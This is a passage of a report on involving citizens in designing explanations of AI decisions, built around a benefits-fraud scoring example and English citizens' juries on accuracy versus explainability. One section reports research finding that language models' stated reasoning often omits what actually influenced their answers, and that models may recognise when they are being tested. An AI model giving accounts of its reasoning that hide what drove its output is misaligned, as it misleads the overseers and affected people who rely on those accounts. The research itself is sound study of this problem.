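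But a question bank that starts from existing methods also has their gaps. *Explaining the Road Not Taken* (2021) compared the bank with explanations of language software and found ten questions that the explanations could not answer well, mostly about a system's limits, usefulness and scope. Liao and colleagues had also talked to designers, not to the people AI systems make decisions about. *Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users* (2023) applied the bank to end users and extended it.

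In *Information That Matters*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) recruited 24 people through a job agency and a housing complex for retirees in order to hear from people with little technical knowledge. Each had to decide whether an institution should adopt either an algorithm that predicts employment or a health wristband for elderly people. Before deciding, they could question a researcher for 15 minutes, and then for another 15 with the original question bank in front of them. People who thought the system risky asked about the intentions behind it, while those who saw little risk asked how it worked. An applicant under investigation will probably belong to the first group, and she can't learn from a feature attribution why the agency decided to use a model.

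The Finnish list of 27 questions supports the same point. Drobotowicz and colleagues gave interviewees sparse descriptions of the four services so that they would notice what was missing. Only seven of the questions concern the AI process itself. Eleven are about data, such as where it came from, who can see it and whether the person consented. The rest cover the service's purpose and benefits, the role of humans, and practical matters such as who is accountable. In the fraud example, several people objected to the idea that the agency might get data from their bank, an objection that even a letter explaining the score perfectly would not have addressed.

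However, *Identifying Explanation Needs* (Deters, Reinhardt and colleagues, 2025) describes two problems with asking people directly. When designers offer a particular explanation, people tend to accept it because it seems to have no downside. Earlier researchers called this the "why-not mentality". When designers ask an open question instead, people have to imagine what they might have wanted, and may guess wrong. A list of 27 desirable answers is therefore a poor guide to what belongs in a letter. Making people choose helps. For example, an agency could ask applicants to pick four facts from a list of ten to fit on a page.

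### Sketching and comparing formats

Once a team knows what to explain, participants can draw or compare several ways of presenting the same content. In Estonia the consultants spent the morning describing a typical working day and its problems. In the afternoon two groups sketched solutions on paper, criticised each other's work and revised it. Both groups chose the same problem, that users did not know how to interpret what OTT displayed. Both also chose text over graphics. One consultant said, "I'm glad when I can just read some text". Text was also easy to copy into a client's action plan. The consultants wanted the text to appear only when they clicked on a factor, together with a suggestion for the client.

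The workshop was useful here, because a researcher who knew only the literature might well have given the consultants another bar chart. Still, some of the sentences the consultants wrote went beyond what the model computes. One said that a client without a driving licence in a rural area would find it harder to get work because fewer workplaces were within reach. That is plausible, but OTT's statistics do not show the cause. Someone who understands the model has to check participants' drafts for such additions, or a well-liked explanation will give reasons the model did not use.

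The Norwegian prototype contained several formats: a diagram of the process with and without AI, a table of the data and the reasons for using it, and an interactive chart of how much each input mattered. The team designed these in fortnightly meetings with the agency and then showed them to citizens. People who knew process diagrams from work loved the diagram, but others couldn't understand it. The chart was received less well. One participant called it "too academic", and another understood what it showed but not why it was there. Many found the data table too long but were glad it was available.

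Peixoto and colleagues had their three active participants compare short and detailed explanations of traffic forecasts. All three got a better overall understanding from the short ones. They found tables hard to picture even when a screen reader read out the headings. Three people are too few to settle the matter, but testing with them can reveal a barrier that sighted testers would miss.

The Los Angeles team plans to handle such differences with explanation personas, which it has not made yet. These are profiles of typical readers that record which formats they prefer, what makes them trust a result and how comfortable they are with uncertainty. Personas would help designers remember that readers differ, but designers working from a profile would have no reader present to correct them when they misread it.

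### Building and testing a prototype

Participants' ideas often need translation before anyone can build them. In the first two workshops that Schneiders and colleagues ran, groups of eight and six people used materials such as Lego and Play-Doh to make 14 imagined AI agents. The researchers then asked 43 people from government, industry and other organisations which of the agents could work and what those agents would require. The Estonian team concluded that researchers should talk to a system's developers before a workshop, so that participants know the technical and legal limits while they design.

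A good test measures whether people understand the explanation and can use it, but many tests mostly measure whether they like it. In the Los Angeles survey, 24 of 28 respondents liked the look of the planned app, and 75 per cent called it very or somewhat fair across neighbourhoods. But no model existed, so they cannot have judged how it would treat different neighbourhoods. Their answers about worries are more useful at this stage: 57 per cent named privacy and data security, and 43 per cent named accuracy and uncertainty.

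In Norway, participants went through the prototype as if they were on sick leave and decided whether to consent to the prediction. The share who felt comfortable with AI in public services rose from about 53 to 65 per cent, a difference of roughly three people in a group of 28. Participants' remarks are more useful to designers than this figure because they identify the exact words and pictures that failed. In a related Norwegian study, Schmager, Grøder and colleagues traced people's positive attitude partly to their high trust in government, so the same pages might reassure fewer people in a country where citizens expect the welfare office to treat them badly.

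Watching people often reveals more than asking them. Eiband and colleagues recorded their testers' screens and saw that several overlooked the buttons that led to more detail. Asking whether people liked the amount of information would not have uncovered this.

### Returning after deployment

None of these projects reports returning to a live system to check how well its explanations worked. The Los Angeles framework proposes doing this in its sixth stage, with updated teaching materials, a checklist for bias, and a plan for handing the work over to whoever runs the app. The likely obstacle is that research grants end and project teams break up, often before the system has many users.

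Deters and colleagues suggest an easier way to notice when people need an explanation. They asked 66 people to recall moments when software they had recently used confused them, and what they did at the time. They drew from the answers 17 signs in users' behaviour, such as going back and forth between screens, and eight kinds of system event. Developers could look for these in a prototype or in the usage data of a finished product. However, the signs come from people's memories of ordinary software, and someone who is scored by an AI system may never use it herself. A benefits agency would need other evidence, such as phone calls from people who don't understand their letter, or objections that arrive after the deadline. A standing group of applicants could read these records twice a year and propose changes.

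### One decision, three readers

If the benefits agency went through these steps with applicants, caseworkers and auditors, the three groups would ask for different things because their tasks differ.

The applicant whose application scored 0.62 wants to know whether she is in trouble and what to do. Her group might settle on a short letter:

> A computer model selected your application for a check. The main reasons are that our register shows a recent move and that your earnings vary from month to month. This does not mean you did anything wrong. If you have not moved, you can call us and we will correct the register. A caseworker, not the model, will decide about your benefit. You can object in writing within six weeks.

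The caseworker has perhaps ten minutes with the file open. He needs the score beside the threshold, the full feature attribution, and the date and source of each entry, so he can see what to verify first. Like the Estonian consultants, he may want sentences he can copy into the file. He also needs a way to report that an entry is wrong.

The auditor wants information about the whole system: how the agency chose the threshold, what data the developers used, when they last changed the model, and how often it flags honest people in each group. If the model flags 12 of every 100 honest tenants but only 5 of every 100 honest homeowners, she will ask the agency why.

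The agency can serve all three with a layered design, in which each reader starts with a short account and can open a fuller one. Schmager and colleagues recommend this approach, and members of the British public helped to shape a two-tier version described later in this report. Here the letter would be the top layer, followed by the caseworker's breakdown and then the auditor's figures. All three layers should draw on the same stored record of the decision, or the applicant may be given a different reason from the one the caseworker sees.

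Layers can fail in two ways. People may never find the lower ones, as happened with the fitness app's testers, so the letter has to contain everything an applicant needs in order to object. Detail can also reassure people who don't read it. One Norwegian participant had only skimmed the data table but said it inspired confidence. Such confidence is justified only if somebody reads the lower layers, which is a good reason to open the auditor's figures to welfare-rights advisers and journalists too. Applicants should also help decide which facts go in which layer, because an agency deciding alone could put its error rates where hardly anyone will look.

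## Why is machine learning hard to design with non-specialists?

Applicants can agree on the wording of a benefits letter, but a year later the model behind it may work differently, and its developers may be unable to say exactly how. In *Does AI make PD obsolete?*, Bratteteig and Verne (2018) asked whether such technology leaves any room for participatory design (PD). They concluded that the classic methods remain useful for parts of the design process, and they traced all the new difficulties they saw to the fact that AI technologies "change unpredictably over time". Hossain and Ahmed (2021), in *Towards a New Participatory Approach for Designing Artificial Intelligence and Data-Driven Technologies*, incorrectly report that Bratteteig and Verne saw no room for PD.

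### The doubts of 2018

Designers struggle to explain a machine learning system to others because they cannot foresee its effects, which depend on the training data and the statistics. Unlike a paper form, which people can judge on the day, a learning system can only be judged after people have lived with it, and by then the project has usually ended. Bratteteig and Verne therefore suggested that participants discuss possible futures, for instance by acting out scenarios, and look for designs that avoid the bad ones. They also worried that when a system learns from every use, people may become so careful not to teach it the wrong thing that they get less out of it.

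Hossain and Ahmed reply that only some machine learning is so opaque. Their example is k-nearest neighbours, a method that judges a new case by the past cases most like it. An agency that used it could truthfully send the letter comparing the applicant with similar people. Their reply is good when someone is free to choose an explainable method, but participants seldom are. Elmqvist and colleagues, summarising earlier research, note that most projects involve participants only after developers have made the core architectural decisions. The reply also doesn't help with language models, which are neural networks, the kind of system Bratteteig and Verne had in mind.

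To address the problem of time, Hossain and Ahmed propose that participants ally with managers, who would approve each model before deployment. This leaves the final decision with managers, and nobody had yet tried the scheme. The worry that using a model also trains it often has a simpler answer. Many models, including the one in the benefits example, stay fixed until a training run that somebody schedules, and a joint board could put that date on its agenda.

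Participatory design projects can also run short of time well before deployment. *Designing AI for Online-to-Offline Safety Risks with Young Women* (2022) describes workshops on apps that introduce strangers to each other. The first study ran over four sessions but did not reach the stage of building a model. Building one took a separate study with mostly new participants, for whom the researchers had to translate the first group's ideas.

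### What sets AI apart from ordinary software

More recently, Elmqvist and colleagues, most of them at Aarhus University in Denmark, identified four difficulties: developers shape a system's behaviour through data, data flows are opaque, output is unpredictable, and more automation can mean less human control. In seven workshops in 2025, the group compared problems from its members' own research and kept those that recurred across several fields, affected participation and set AI apart from conventional software. The list reflects the judgement of researchers committed to participatory design, and none of their five case studies comes from government services. Still, each problem could easily disrupt a workshop on the benefits letter.

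A machine learning model's behaviour comes from data, so participants have no written rule to object to. In an older system, they might have found the line "flag anyone who moved in the last three months" and asked the agency to delete it. With machine learning, the nearest equivalent is to change the past cases the model learned from. Participants could ask the developers to leave out the years when investigators concentrated on poorer tenants, but nobody would know how this affected the scores until the developers had retrained the model, and the workshop would have to meet again to see the result.

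A project in Danish high schools shows that lay people can work directly with data. Pupils marked the sentiment in texts they were already studying, such as Hans Christian Andersen's fairy tales. Their teacher then led them through testing a model on these labels and improving it. The project pooled the labels from several classes and gave the trained models back to the classes. This worked because the pupils knew the subject, just as applicants know what a change of address involves. Benefit records, unlike fairy tales, are private, so an agency would have to anonymise its cases or invent realistic ones. The project also took more time than most teachers have, and its community of teachers has not grown beyond the pilot school.

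Opaque data flows make it hard to answer participants who ask where information comes from and who can see it, as the Finnish interviewees often did. The agency may not know the answers when a supplier has combined several sources or keeps the contract terms secret. Training makes tracing harder because it combines past cases in the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. The agency can tell an applicant that it used her entry in the address register, but usually not which earlier applicants' cases produced the +0.20 beside that entry. Elmqvist and colleagues want communities to negotiate continually over which data a system may use, instead of giving permission once. To do that, workshop participants need the supplier's answers before anyone drafts a letter.

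Unpredictable output matters most if the agency has a language model write each letter afresh. The model can produce different text from identical input, so participants can approve only a sample. Suppose it leaves out the right to object in one letter in 200, and participants read 20 letters. The chance that at least one of the 20 has the fault is 1 − 0.995²⁰, or about 10 per cent, so they would probably approve the system. Among 10,000 applicants, about 50 would then not learn that they could object. A fixed template avoids this. If the agency insists on generated letters, participants should spend their time on the standard that every letter must meet and on how often somebody checks the letters.

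The balance between automation and human control determines the purpose of an explanation. Elmqvist and colleagues point out that more automation saves people effort but gives them fewer chances to correct the system or learn from it. They think the people concerned should decide the balance, since it differs between tasks. The applicants' draft letter contained the sentence "A caseworker, not the model, will decide about your benefit." That sentence becomes false if the agency later lets a flag suspend payments automatically, and it is already misleading if caseworkers have so little time that they confirm every flag. Participants can't know whether to promise applicants that a caseworker will decide unless they have discussed the caseworker's role.

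### Explanations that the system cannot truthfully give

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it describes what produced the model's output. Readers can't judge faithfulness from the text, and workshop participants may choose an unfaithful draft because it is the clearest and kindest.

Imagine the applicants complain that their letter doesn't explain why moving house should count against anyone. One of them suggests adding, "People who move often forget to tell us about their new rent." The others like it because it sounds less like an accusation and tells readers what to check. But the model contains only a link between recent moves and past findings of overpayment, and that link may reflect where investigators looked. If the agency printed the sentence, it would give thousands of people a reason that nobody had established.

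A developer in the room could catch this problem. The agency might then investigate whether people who move often forget to report their rent, or present the sentence as advice rather than as the reason for the flag. Other requests are harder to meet. If a score results from forty small contributions, a letter cannot truthfully give the single decisive reason that participants may want.

Even a faithful explanation can go out of date. Suppose the agency retrains its model every January on the latest investigations. The applicant applies again with exactly the same circumstances. Last year her score was 0.62, with 0.20 for the change of address and 0.15 for varying income. The new attribution is:

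0.30 (base) + 0.08 (recent change of address) + 0.20 (varying income) − 0.03 (everything else) = 0.55

The agency flags her both times because both scores exceed 0.50. Nothing about her has changed, but the main reason was her address last year and is her income now. Each explanation accurately describes the model that produced it, but an applicant with both letters could reasonably suspect the agency of making up its reasons.

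Retraining can also make a rule that participants chose work badly. To keep the letter short, they might have agreed to mention every input that adds at least 0.10 to the score. Last year's letter would then have listed both the move and the income. This year the move adds only 0.08, so the letter lists only the income. If the register is wrong and the applicant never moved, she can no longer learn of the error from the letter, even though correcting it would lower her score from 0.55 to 0.47 and still clear her. The participants approved the rule after seeing one model's numbers, so they would need to test it again on every new model.

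Murray-Rust and colleagues criticise the usual ideal of transparency for assuming, among other things, that a system will stay the same while people observe it. *Co-Producing AI* (Mushkani, Berard and colleagues, 2025) responds to the same difficulty by keeping citizens involved from the framing of the problem through to maintenance, with shared checkpoints and a community right of veto. In the benefits case, a joint board would read a set of typical letters from each retrained model and could stop the agency from using that model. The scheme is still a proposal, based on a literature review and four workshops in Montréal with 20 researchers, practitioners and civil-society advocates. One participant warned that monthly meetings would continue "only if the budget covers childcare and travel".

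### Two methods, two rankings

Conflicting reasons can also arise without retraining, because two attribution methods can rank the inputs differently for the same applicant and the same model.

This time, a recent move can appear in two records, the address register and the tax file. The model adds 0.24 once, whether the move appears in one record or both. Varying income adds 0.11, and everything else subtracts 0.03. An application with none of these features scores 0.30. The applicant's recent move appears in both records and her income varies, so she scores 0.30 + 0.24 + 0.11 − 0.03 = 0.62.

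SHAP adds the inputs one at a time and averages each input's effect on the score over every possible order. Whichever address record comes first adds 0.24 and the other then adds nothing, so each gets 0.12 on average. A simpler method removes one input at a time from the complete application and measures how far the score falls.

| Input | Credit from SHAP | Fall in score when this input alone is removed |
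|---|---|---|
| Move shown in the address register | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| Move shown in the tax file | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| Varying income | 0.11 | 0.11 |

SHAP ranks the two address records highest, while the removal method ranks income first and gives the address records no weight. Neither ranking is wrong, because SHAP divides credit for the score among the inputs and the removal method measures how the score would change if one input were removed.

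The applicant needs to know that if both address records are wrong, correcting both would lower her score to 0.38 and remove the flag. Neither ranking shows this. Correcting only the register would leave her score at 0.62, and steady earnings alone would lower it to 0.51, which is still above the threshold. If a workshop asked only for "the main reasons", a developer would choose the method, perhaps without realising that the choice affected anyone. Participants can help make this choice without learning the averaging procedure. They can say whether the letter should help people understand the score or get it changed, and then ask the developer to show them a few awkward cases like this one.

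The example also complicates the most obvious test of faithfulness, which is to change the input that a draft names and run the model again. If the score changes, the input mattered, but the score can stay the same even when the input mattered, because another record was having the same effect.

### Can a language model explain itself?

Designers may not be able to skip all this by asking a language model for its reasons, because the answer is more generated text and may not describe the computation that produced the decision. The answer will be in fluent prose, which many workshop participants would prefer to a chart, as the Estonian employment consultants did.

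In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of internal pathways estimated the rough sum while another computed its last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it instead described the schoolbook method of carrying the one.

Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, give people more to inspect. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues added hints to test questions and examined the cases where a hint changed a model's answer. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. Newer models may differ. Written reasoning tends to be more reliable on hard problems, where the model needs the steps to reach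 an answer, but changes in training could make it less reliable even there. A single benefits application may be easy enough for a model to judge without relying on the steps it writes down.

The alternative is to look inside the model, as interpretability research aims to do. Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, where the company's interpretability team publishes its work, calls it a surprising fact about language models that "nobody really knows how they work internally". In October 2025 the team reported evidence that these models can introspect on their internal states. That makes truthful self-explanation more conceivable, but an agency would need to know that a particular account was true, and evidence of some ability to introspect can't establish that.

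Some researchers have since adopted more modest goals. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda described how the team he leads at Google DeepMind moved towards work that researchers can test on today's models. One influence he cites is Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognises when someone is testing it. Such research can improve safety without explaining how a model reached a particular decision, but an applicant's letter would have to give that explanation.

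A language model can still help with the letter if it only puts into plain words an attribution that the scoring model produced and the agency stored. Staff can compare each letter with the stored numbers. If a language model makes the assessment itself, participants should know, before they choose a format, that nobody can vouch for the reasons it gives. They could still design an honest notice about the process, because the agency knows which records it used, who will review the case and how people can object. They might also decide that such a notice is not enough for decisions about people's income.

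### One model for countless uses

The benefits agency has its own scoring model, but many services now run on a foundation model, a large general-purpose model on which developers build many different products. In *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models*, Suresh, Tseng and colleagues (2024) argue that this creates a "participatory ceiling", because affected communities can have only a limited influence on a model meant for almost every purpose. Applicants in a workshop know which decision is at stake and can picture what might go wrong. People asked to improve a general model have no specific decision to consider, since the same model may draft a poem, a diagnosis and a benefits letter. The large companies that build most of these models also aren't accountable to any particular community.

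Suresh and colleagues support this by examining how developers already collect human input. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two outputs, and developers use the ratings to train the model to produce the kind people prefer. Suresh and colleagues class this as consultation in every respect, because the developer sets the goal and raters can influence the model only through their comparisons. They rate public exercises in writing rules for a model as somewhat more participatory (a later section describes some), but participants can't be sure how their input will affect the model.

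Suresh and colleagues propose moving most of the participation closer to actual uses. They add a "subfloor", a term borrowed from carpentry, between the foundation model and the finished application, or "surface". At the subfloor, people in one field, such as journalism or clinical care, develop shared technical tools, standards and governance. At the surface, the people affected by an application shape it. For example, a subfloor for reproductive health could support a chatbot that answers patients' questions about fertility.

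For benefits, several welfare agencies and claimants' groups could build a shared subfloor by writing a standard for letters, collecting difficult test cases like the one with two address records, and agreeing on which kinds of explanation are too unreliable to use. Each agency would then design its own letter with its own applicants. Workshops wouldn't have to start from scratch, and participants would have specific harms to consider. But an application inherits the limits of its foundation model, so if the model can't produce a faithful explanation of its reasoning, local design won't produce one either.

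Elmqvist and colleagues accept that community processes cannot overcome the cost of training a foundation model, and they too concentrate on the systems built on top. But they find the subfloor proposal incomplete because it stops short of a full design process. The ceiling may also be lower for some questions than for others. Patients and benefits applicants will disagree about what a good answer looks like, but both could reasonably demand to know when the developer changes the model, and the developer could grant that demand once for everybody.

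In *Participation versus scale*, Young, Ehsan and colleagues (2024) see a wider conflict between local participation and global products. Commercial AI development is centralised, while participation happens in many places at once. Companies also tend to define the public as something they can calculate, whereas participatory projects often work with people who see themselves as a group because they share a problem. A sample of 1,000 adults balanced by age and region might include hardly anyone whose benefits an agency has investigated, while a tenants' association might include dozens. And companies tend to value public input for what it does for the product, but the people giving it may think they are owed a say whether or not it improves the product.

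One response is to stop expecting participation to match the scale of the product. *How Democratic is Open AI's Democratic Inputs Program?* (Moats and Ganguly, 2024) questions the assumptions that participation must scale and must concern a single model. Young and colleagues argue instead that participation could grow with infrastructure investment comparable to what allowed commercial AI to scale. In Masakhane, the African translation community, hundreds of volunteers in many countries do technical work together, though they chose a task they could divide by language. Writing for Tech Policy Press, Young argues that the conflict can be resolved because communities can direct developers to real local problems.

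A single applicant has no influence over the company whose model her agency rents, but the agency, as a customer, could ask for a contract that requires the supplier to give notice of every new version and keep the old one running until the joint board has read a fresh set of letters. A supplier might refuse one small agency but would find it harder to refuse twenty buying together.

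## What do citizens choose when a fuller explanation costs accuracy?

A benefits agency could avoid many of these problems by choosing a model simple enough for its staff to explain in full. But if the simpler model made more mistakes, applicants would get clearer letters, but more of them would be wrongly flagged. In February 2019, two citizens' juries in England were asked whether AI systems should explain their decisions even if this made the decisions less accurate. A citizens' jury is a small group, chosen to resemble the population, that hears evidence for several days, deliberates and votes.

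The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, could use the answer in the guidance on explaining AI decisions that the government had asked it to write with the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI. The ICO commissioned the juries with a patient-safety research centre at the University of Manchester, and its *Project explAIn* (2019) describes how the juries worked. In *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021) analysed the votes and the jurors' reasons.

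### Five days in Coventry and Manchester

The organisers advertised mainly on a job website, and 451 people applied. They chose 18 for each city so that the jurors roughly matched the English population in age, gender, ethnicity, education and employment. They also tried to match the public's existing views, and 23 of the 36 jurors said beforehand that they were uncomfortable with fully automating more decisions. The organisers used telephone interviews to screen out people with special knowledge or a conflicting interest. Each juror received £500, plus £25 for expenses. Only people who had applied could be selected, although the Jefferson Center, the American organisation whose facilitators led both juries, lists the recruitment method as "random selection".

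On the first two days, the jurors heard one witness on the trade-off between accuracy and explanation and another on the law. A third, Andre Freitas, argued for accuracy, and a fourth, Alan Winfield, argued for explanations. Then they spent two days on four scenarios, and a fifth witness described what information each system could provide. The jurors discussed each scenario in small groups and voted anonymously. On the last day, they answered general questions.

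Three independent reviewers checked all the materials for bias towards either side, and both juries had the same facilitators, witnesses and programme. The researchers who designed the juries were supposed to stay out of the analysis of what jurors said, but one of them, Niels Peek, helped to refine the final themes.

In every scenario, jurors chose between the same three imaginary systems:

| System | Accuracy | What it can explain |
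|---|---|---|
| Fully explained (an expert system, which follows written rules) | 75%, below a human expert | The reasoning from start to end |
| Partly explained (a random forest, which combines many decision trees) | 85%, equal to a human expert | Which inputs matter, but not how |
| Unexplained (deep learning, which uses large neural networks) | 95%, above a human expert | Almost nothing |

### What the jurors chose

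| Scenario | Fully explained | Partly explained | Unexplained | Jurors who called an explanation very or fairly important |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing a stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 | 10 |
| Matching donated kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 | 13 |
| Shortlisting job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 | 24 |
| Offering offenders rehabilitation instead of prosecution | 15 | 13 | 8 | 26 |

Jurors preferred accuracy by a wide margin in medicine, but preferred explanation elsewhere. The most striking vote was on criminal justice, where 15 jurors chose a fully explained system that would make 250 mistakes in 1,000 cases over an unexplained one that would make 50.

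The two cities voted alike except on recruitment. Manchester's jurors split evenly, six for each system, while 14 of Coventry's 18 chose the partly explained one. Both juries had heard the same evidence, so the Coventry jury alone would have given the ICO a misleadingly clear answer on recruitment.

In the stroke scenario, jurors wanted a fast and correct diagnosis, and one pointed out that patients don't usually ask how doctors reached it. A group in Coventry compared a kidney match to the lottery, where "you just need to know that you won". Some added that patients could not change the medical facts behind the decision. A rejected job applicant, however, could use feedback to do better next time, and jurors doubted there was a single best candidate for a more accurate system to find. In the criminal justice scenario, they wanted explanations that could show whether a decision was biased.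 One juror thought accuracy mattered less there "because the data [are] so subjective anyway", but another favoured the system that gave no explanations because it would remove individual officers' bias.

Most jurors cared less about explanations in situations where a human decision-maker would not normally give one. Only one juror thought AI decisions needed explaining in such situations, and nobody wanted an explanation in every context. Following human practice is a reasonable starting point, but it can preserve bad habits. If benefits officials have never told people why they were selected for investigation, that is a poor reason to withhold an explanation when a model makes the selection.

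### What the regulator did with the votes

The juries could only advise the ICO, so they count as consultation on Arnstein's ladder. In March 2019 the ICO discussed the findings at three round tables with 57 people who worked with AI decisions, 43 of them from the private sector. The participants generally thought the jurors' demands were modest and achievable. Some executives said organisations blamed technical difficulty for the lack of explanations when the real obstacle was cost.

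Van der Veer and colleagues concluded that policymakers should set different rules for different fields, because always requiring an explanation might not serve people well. The ICO accepted that context matters, but it did not tell hospitals that they could leave explanations out. The jurors had voted on systems that explained their decisions fully, partly or hardly at all. In their May 2020 guidance, the ICO and the Turing Institute divided explanation into six types. A rationale explanation gives the reasons for a decision, and a responsibility explanation tells people whom to contact about it. The other types cover data, fairness, impact, and safety and performance.

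The ICO's *What are the contextual factors?*, part of this guidance, lists five factors that affect which type of explanation people want: the field, the impact of the decision, the kind of data, the urgency and the audience. The ICO says it identified them from its own research, particularly with members of the public, and they resemble the jurors' reasoning. For an urgent decision, the ICO advises organisations to start with what the result means for the person and how safe and reliable the system is. For a decision based on social data, such as measurements of people's behaviour, it advises them to explain where the data came from and how they guard against discrimination. Even an online shop that recommends products should explain its basic rationale and who is responsible.

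A hospital that followed this advice could still use the unexplained system for strokes, but it would have to tell patients something about how well the system performs. That goes beyond what the jurors voted for. It fits the ICO's 2019 point that people who don't want to follow the reasoning may still want to know that somebody has checked the system.

Under the ICO's *Task 3*, organisations should also consider their field and the possible impact on people before choosing an opaque model, and check that the tools for explaining it suit their purpose. The ICO's *Part 1 The basics of explaining AI* describes the guidance as good practice, not a statutory code, so it isn't binding by itself. According to the ICO's *Explaining decisions made with AI*, the ICO put the guidance under review after the Data (Use and Access) Act became law in June 2025. The five factors were still in the text in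 July 2026. Between March and May 2026, the ICO (2026) consulted on separate draft guidance about automated decisions.

### Would a different question have changed the votes?

The organisers made up the accuracy figures to give jurors a clear choice and did not base them on real systems. The ICO admits that this may have led jurors to trust accuracy too much, especially as they heard little about how robust such systems are. The wording may also have encouraged them to think of the majority who receive a correct decision. Some round-table participants doubted that jurors would have given up explanations so readily if they had imagined being misdiagnosed.

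The witnesses differed between scenarios as well. In the medical ones, jurors heard from a kidney patient waiting for a donor and a support worker from the Stroke Association. In the others, they heard from recruitment staff and criminal justice experts, but not from a rejected applicant or an offender. Van der Veer and colleagues acknowledge that this may have affected the comparison. A single accuracy figure also doesn't show who is harmed by the errors. A system could be right 95 per cent of the time and still make most of its mistakes about one ethnic group.

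McGrath (2021), in *Accuracy and Explainability in Artificial Intelligence*, a short paper for the information-systems conference ICIS, reanalysed the juries' findings using the concept of ambivalence. McGrath argues that they "might be otherwise" with some additional metrics and a wider range of possible explanations. The published votes do contain signs of ambivalence. In the kidney scenario, 13 jurors called an explanation very or fairly important, but only three chose a system that offered one. At least ten of the 33 who chose a system without an explanation therefore gave up something they valued.

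People answer differently when they don't have to give up accuracy for an explanation. Van der Veer and colleagues cite a survey of 170 physicians in which 88 per cent preferred explainable AI, but nobody asked them how much accuracy they would give up for it.

For *Investigating choices regarding the accuracy-transparency trade-off of AI-based systems across contexts* (2025), Hunsicker, König and Langer put almost the same choice to 468 people online, in a study that took each person about seven minutes. Each participant imagined choosing a system for an organisation in one field (medicine, hiring, credit or criminal justice), and the options were again 75, 85 and 95 per cent accurate. Participants again favoured accuracy more in medicine than in the other fields, but the field and the study's other manipulations together explained only about 4 per cent of the variation in their choices.

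The online study and the juries differ mostly on medicine. The study's statistical model implies that, among people who saw error rates and did not expect to justify their choice, about 41 per cent would pick the most accurate system in medicine and 27 per cent in hiring. Among the jurors, 25 per cent picked the most accurate system for recruitment, 86 per cent for stroke and 92 per cent for kidneys. One possible reason is that the online study's medical case was the risk of developing an eye disease, which leaves a patient more time to ask questions than a stroke does. Another is that five days of evidence and discussion may have pushed the jurors towards accuracy. The two studies differ in too many ways to show which reason is right.

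Hunsicker and colleagues also tested the effect of wording. Half the participants read that a system was right in 95 per cent of cases and half that it was wrong in 5 per cent, with matching versions for the other two systems. The wording made no significant difference to their choices. This slightly eases the worry about the juries' wording, although reading about a 5 per cent error rate is very different from imagining oneself among the 5 per cent. Participants who enjoy exploring technology leaned towards transparent systems, while those who readily trust machines leaned towards accurate ones, so a jury's result could depend on who answers the advertisement.

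### Does a good explanation have to cost accuracy?

The jurors had to assume that a fuller explanation costs accuracy. A few months later, the ICO wrote that there may be a trade-off for very complex systems, such as those based on deep learning. But *ICO publishes blog post on AI and trade-offs between data protection principles* (2019), a summary by the law firm Covington, reports that the ICO considered the trade-off "often a false dichotomy". Van der Veer and colleagues note that relatively simple models are sometimes as accurate as complex ones. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need!*, cites four studies from 2020 to 2022 that found no clear inverse relation between explainability and accuracy, and says it is unclear how strict the trade-off is.

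The answer also depends on what counts as an explanation. A benefits agency could run SHAP on a deep learning model and print the results in its letter, which would keep the model's accuracy and make the decision look fully explained. The applicant still could not trace the decision from start to end, and another method might rank the reasons differently, as in the example of the two address records. The jurors never considered this option, although the ICO's *Part 2* covers tools for extracting explanations from opaque models. Hunsicker and colleagues point out that such methods themselves need validation.

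An agency can test whether there is a trade-off for its own decisions by training a simple model and a complex one on the same past cases and comparing their errors. If they do equally well, it should use the simple one, as PANELFIT recommends in *Opting for the technical solution*, a set of European data protection guidelines. If the simple model does worse, applicants have actual figures to discuss. Where there is a trade-off, PANELFIT's advice closely resembles the juries' votes. Accuracy may come first in healthcare, explanation matters much more in policing, and recruitment needs both about equally.

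### Can explanations lead to better decisions?

The case for unexplained systems is strongest in medicine. The philosopher Alex John London argues that preferring an explainable system to a more accurate one can harm patients whose diseases go undiagnosed. Buijsman, also assuming that only outcomes matter, replies that in high-stakes settings a person usually makes the final decision, and an accurate model helps only if that person relies on it at the right moments.

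People often fail to benefit from a model's accuracy. In one experiment that Buijsman describes, participants judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. The model was right 86 per cent of the time, but people scored 53.9 per cent with its help and 55.5 per cent without, largely because they stuck to their own answer in most disagreements. In another, 181 professional recruiters assessed job applicants. Those with an 85-per-cent-accurate model did worse than those with a 75-per-cent-accurate one, because they put in less effort. A juror in Coventry had warned of this problem in the stroke scenario, saying that doctors would sometimes follow a nearly infallible machine when it was wrong.

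Whether explanations solve the problem is less clear. Buijsman concedes that feature attributions and counterfactuals did little to improve people's decisions in most experiments, and suggests that these methods failed to make the models understandable. Explanations designed to make checking easier did help in a few studies. Buijsman also accepts that an argument from outcomes cannot count against an opaque system that still produces better results in practice.

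Explanations can also improve outcomes by helping people to contest mistakes. Whether this makes up for the lost accuracy depends on the size of the gap. If the benefits agency used the juries' fully explained system on 1,000 applications, it would make 250 mistakes, compared with 50 for the unexplained system. Assuming nobody corrected those 50, appeals would have to correct 200 of the 250, or 80 per cent, for the explained system to do as well. That is implausible, partly because applicants whom the agency wrongly clears have no reason to complain. But if the explained system were 93 per cent accurate, it would make 70 mistakes, and correcting 20 of them would be enough. The organisers' invented gap of 20 percentage points therefore made explanations look much less worthwhile than a small gap would have.

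Buijsman proposes avoiding systems whose output is nearly the decision itself, with a person merely checking it. An opaque model could still support people in other ways, as long as they can explain the final decision without referring to the model. The jurors could not choose this arrangement.

### Who decides what a jury may discuss?

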